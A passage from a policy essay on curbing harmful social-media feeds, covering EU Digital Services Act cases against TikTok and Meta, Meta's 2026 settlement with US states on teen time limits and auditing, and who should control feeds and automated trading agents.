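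Controls aimed at children have been little used or have had little effect. *The Washington Post* reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022, and that fewer than 10% of the parents involved had changed a setting, so parents had adjusted the settings of less than 1% of teenagers. After TikTok introduced a time-limit prompt that users could dismiss, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents quoted in Kentucky's lawsuit against the company.

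These results don't prove that people are happy with the default feed. A user might want less of it but not know which button to press, or might dismiss a prompt late at night that she would have followed earlier in the day. She has more trouble acting on the harm than recognising it.

### The European cases on addictive design

The Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including risks to mental health and to children. The European Commission enforces these duties and has used them against features that encourage compulsive use.

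The European Commission's fastest case concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded users for watching videos and liking posts with points they could exchange for vouchers. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it two days later, and in August it made a binding promise not to bring it back in the EU. The Commission could act quickly because the scheme was new, easy to separate from the rest of the app, and plainly designed to reward more viewing.

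The case against TikTok's main app has been slower. The Commission opened it in February 2024 and reached a preliminary finding that the design broke the law only in February 2026. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. In its view, TikTok had not properly assessed the harm these could do and had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as the time children spent on the app at night. It said TikTok might need to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and change the recommender. The preliminary finding doesn't bind TikTok, which can dispute it or offer changes. A final decision against TikTok could carry a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

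The Commission also opened a case against Facebook and Instagram in May 2024, partly over whether their design encourages addictive behaviour in children. The TikTok investigation took about two years to reach a preliminary finding. If the Commission is right that TikTok's design is harmful, a teenager who was 13 when the investigation began and kept using the app was exposed to that harm until she was about 15.

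### Meta's settlement with the states

Controls on Meta's feeds have gone further in the United States, where nearly every state sued the company. The states alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to make young people use them compulsively and had misled the public about the risks. Meta settled on 26 August 2026, about a week into a trial in Oakland, California, without admitting wrongdoing.

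Meta (2026) puts the payment at about $18 billion over ten years. It guarantees $12.7 billion, and the rest depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and making matching payments. State officials give a maximum of $17.1 billion, but their announcements leave out Texas, which Meta counts as a participant. The Cyprus Mail reports that Florida and New Mexico did not join. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved the agreement with 29 of the states the day it was announced. The settlement's deadlines began to run on 27 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

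The table lists the main changes for users under 18 in the participating states.

| Change | Applies by default? | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day across both apps | Yes | Time |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Yes | Time |
| Prompts every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes a day | Yes | Time |
| Most notifications muted at night and in school hours | Yes | Return visits |
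| Like counts hidden | Yes | Comparison with others |
| Autoplay off | No | Automatic viewing |
| Feed without personalised recommendations | No | Ranking |

Direct messages are exempt from the two-hour limit and the night block. A parent can lift both restrictions, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), although the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) describes the two-hour limit as a "hard-cap".

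The time limits may work better than TikTok's prompt because a teenager can't dismiss them alone. They also stay in place if parents do nothing, which matters because so few parents change the settings. For the controls in the last two rows, a teenager or parent has to turn autoplay off or choose the non-personalised feed. Judging by earlier controls, many probably won't, though the settlement requires Meta to remind teenagers about the non-personalised feed from time to time.

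### Who checks Meta

An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance with its settlement on teen social media use once a year for five years, although most of the terms last for ten. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor, who can examine raw data, internal documents and systems, speak to staff, and take concerns straight to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

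This arrangement gives some people outside the company a view that earlier critics of Meta lacked, but it is less open to everyone else. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that there will be public summaries. It also says that the deal creates no new right for private parties and that only the courts and the participating governments can enforce it.

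Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who testified at the trial, sees a larger gap. In The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026), he praises the section on age checks for including measurement, independent testing and goals, but objects that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". An auditor might confirm that every promised feature works without being able to tell whether teenagers are sleeping better. The agreement does set up an independent research foundation, and Meta will give it data from users who consent. The foundation's findings could help, though these users may differ from those who don't consent.

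### Whether the settlement reaches the objective

Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* points out that the settlement does not require Meta to give up personalised recommendations, targeted advertising or the algorithms behind its main feeds. For a teenager who stays on the default feed, the settlement limits exposure to the ranking but does not change the ranking's objective.

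In the three-item feed, videos like C hold a viewer for 14 minutes and have a value to her of −3, while videos like B last six minutes and have a value of +5. A girl who watches only videos like C for three hours sees about 13 of them, with a total value of about −39. A two-hour limit reduces the harm by a third, to about −26. If the ranker's objective were changed so that it showed her videos like B for the same two hours, she would see 20, with a total value of +100.

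A daily limit weakens Meta's incentive to make videos more gripping, because a teenager who has used up her two hours can't spend any more time there that day. But a more gripping video can still gain time from everyone below the limit, and Meta applies the same engagement measures to adults, who have no limit. The payment has little effect on the incentive, because the guaranteed part doesn't depend on how much harm feeds do in future. That part averages $1.27 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's roughly $200 billion revenue in 2025. The risk of further lawsuits probably matters more.

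Time saved on Instagram may also go to other apps, as it did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. Meta makes a similar point when it calls on TikTok and YouTube to accept the same terms. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap all accept them, the combined two-hour limit would become one hour on each app, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose an hour, but one who splits her time equally between Instagram and Facebook would keep both hours.

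The condition also gives Meta a commercial reason to want the same limits on its rivals. Because teenagers might move elsewhere, a new app can count as one of the rivals that must adopt the terms before the stricter limits apply, if it attracts at least five million teenagers for 30 minutes a day over four months. TikTok took a first step in September by settling with Alabama for up to $300 million, according to the Cyprus Mail. The amount depends on whether most other states reach similar agreements.

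### Who should hold the controls

The table compares a runaway trading agent with a manipulative one and with a harmful feed.

| | Runaway trading agent | Manipulative trading agent | Harmful feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Minutes | Seconds per trade, perhaps for years | Months or years |
| Who loses | Mostly the owner | Other traders | Users, families and schools |
| Who can see it | The firm, if it watches its positions | Exchanges and regulators | Mainly the platform |
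| Who has a reason to stop it | The owner | Other traders and regulators | Users, parents and regulators |

The owner of a trading agent should hold its kill function, because the owner loses money every minute the agent is out of control and can act faster than a regulator. Software should enforce the limits without waiting for approval. Regulators still have to set a minimum standard and test it, because a firm won't pay to prevent losses that fall on others. Firms may also fail to protect themselves, as Knight Capital did when it didn't enforce the limit that protected its own money.

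A manipulative agent needs a controller who doesn't share its profits. Exchanges are well placed to detect and block false orders, but they earn fees from heavy traders, so a regulator should be able to see the same records and intervene.

Platforms can change a feed quickly, as Meta did around the 2020 election, but they lack a steady reason to give up engagement for their users' benefit. Users have such a reason, but need settings that last and defaults that protect them when they do nothing. Users also can't see effects that appear only across millions of people. Auditors and regulators therefore need access to the platform's data, and somebody outside the company needs the power to order a change in the ranking when time limits aren't enough.

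That power is also dangerous, because an official who could choose which topics a feed promotes could bury criticism of the government. It would be safer to let a regulator order a measurable result, such as fewer children using the app after midnight, and let the company's engineers decide how to achieve it. Courts would still need to review the orders, because regulators can disguise a preference about what people read as a rule about results.
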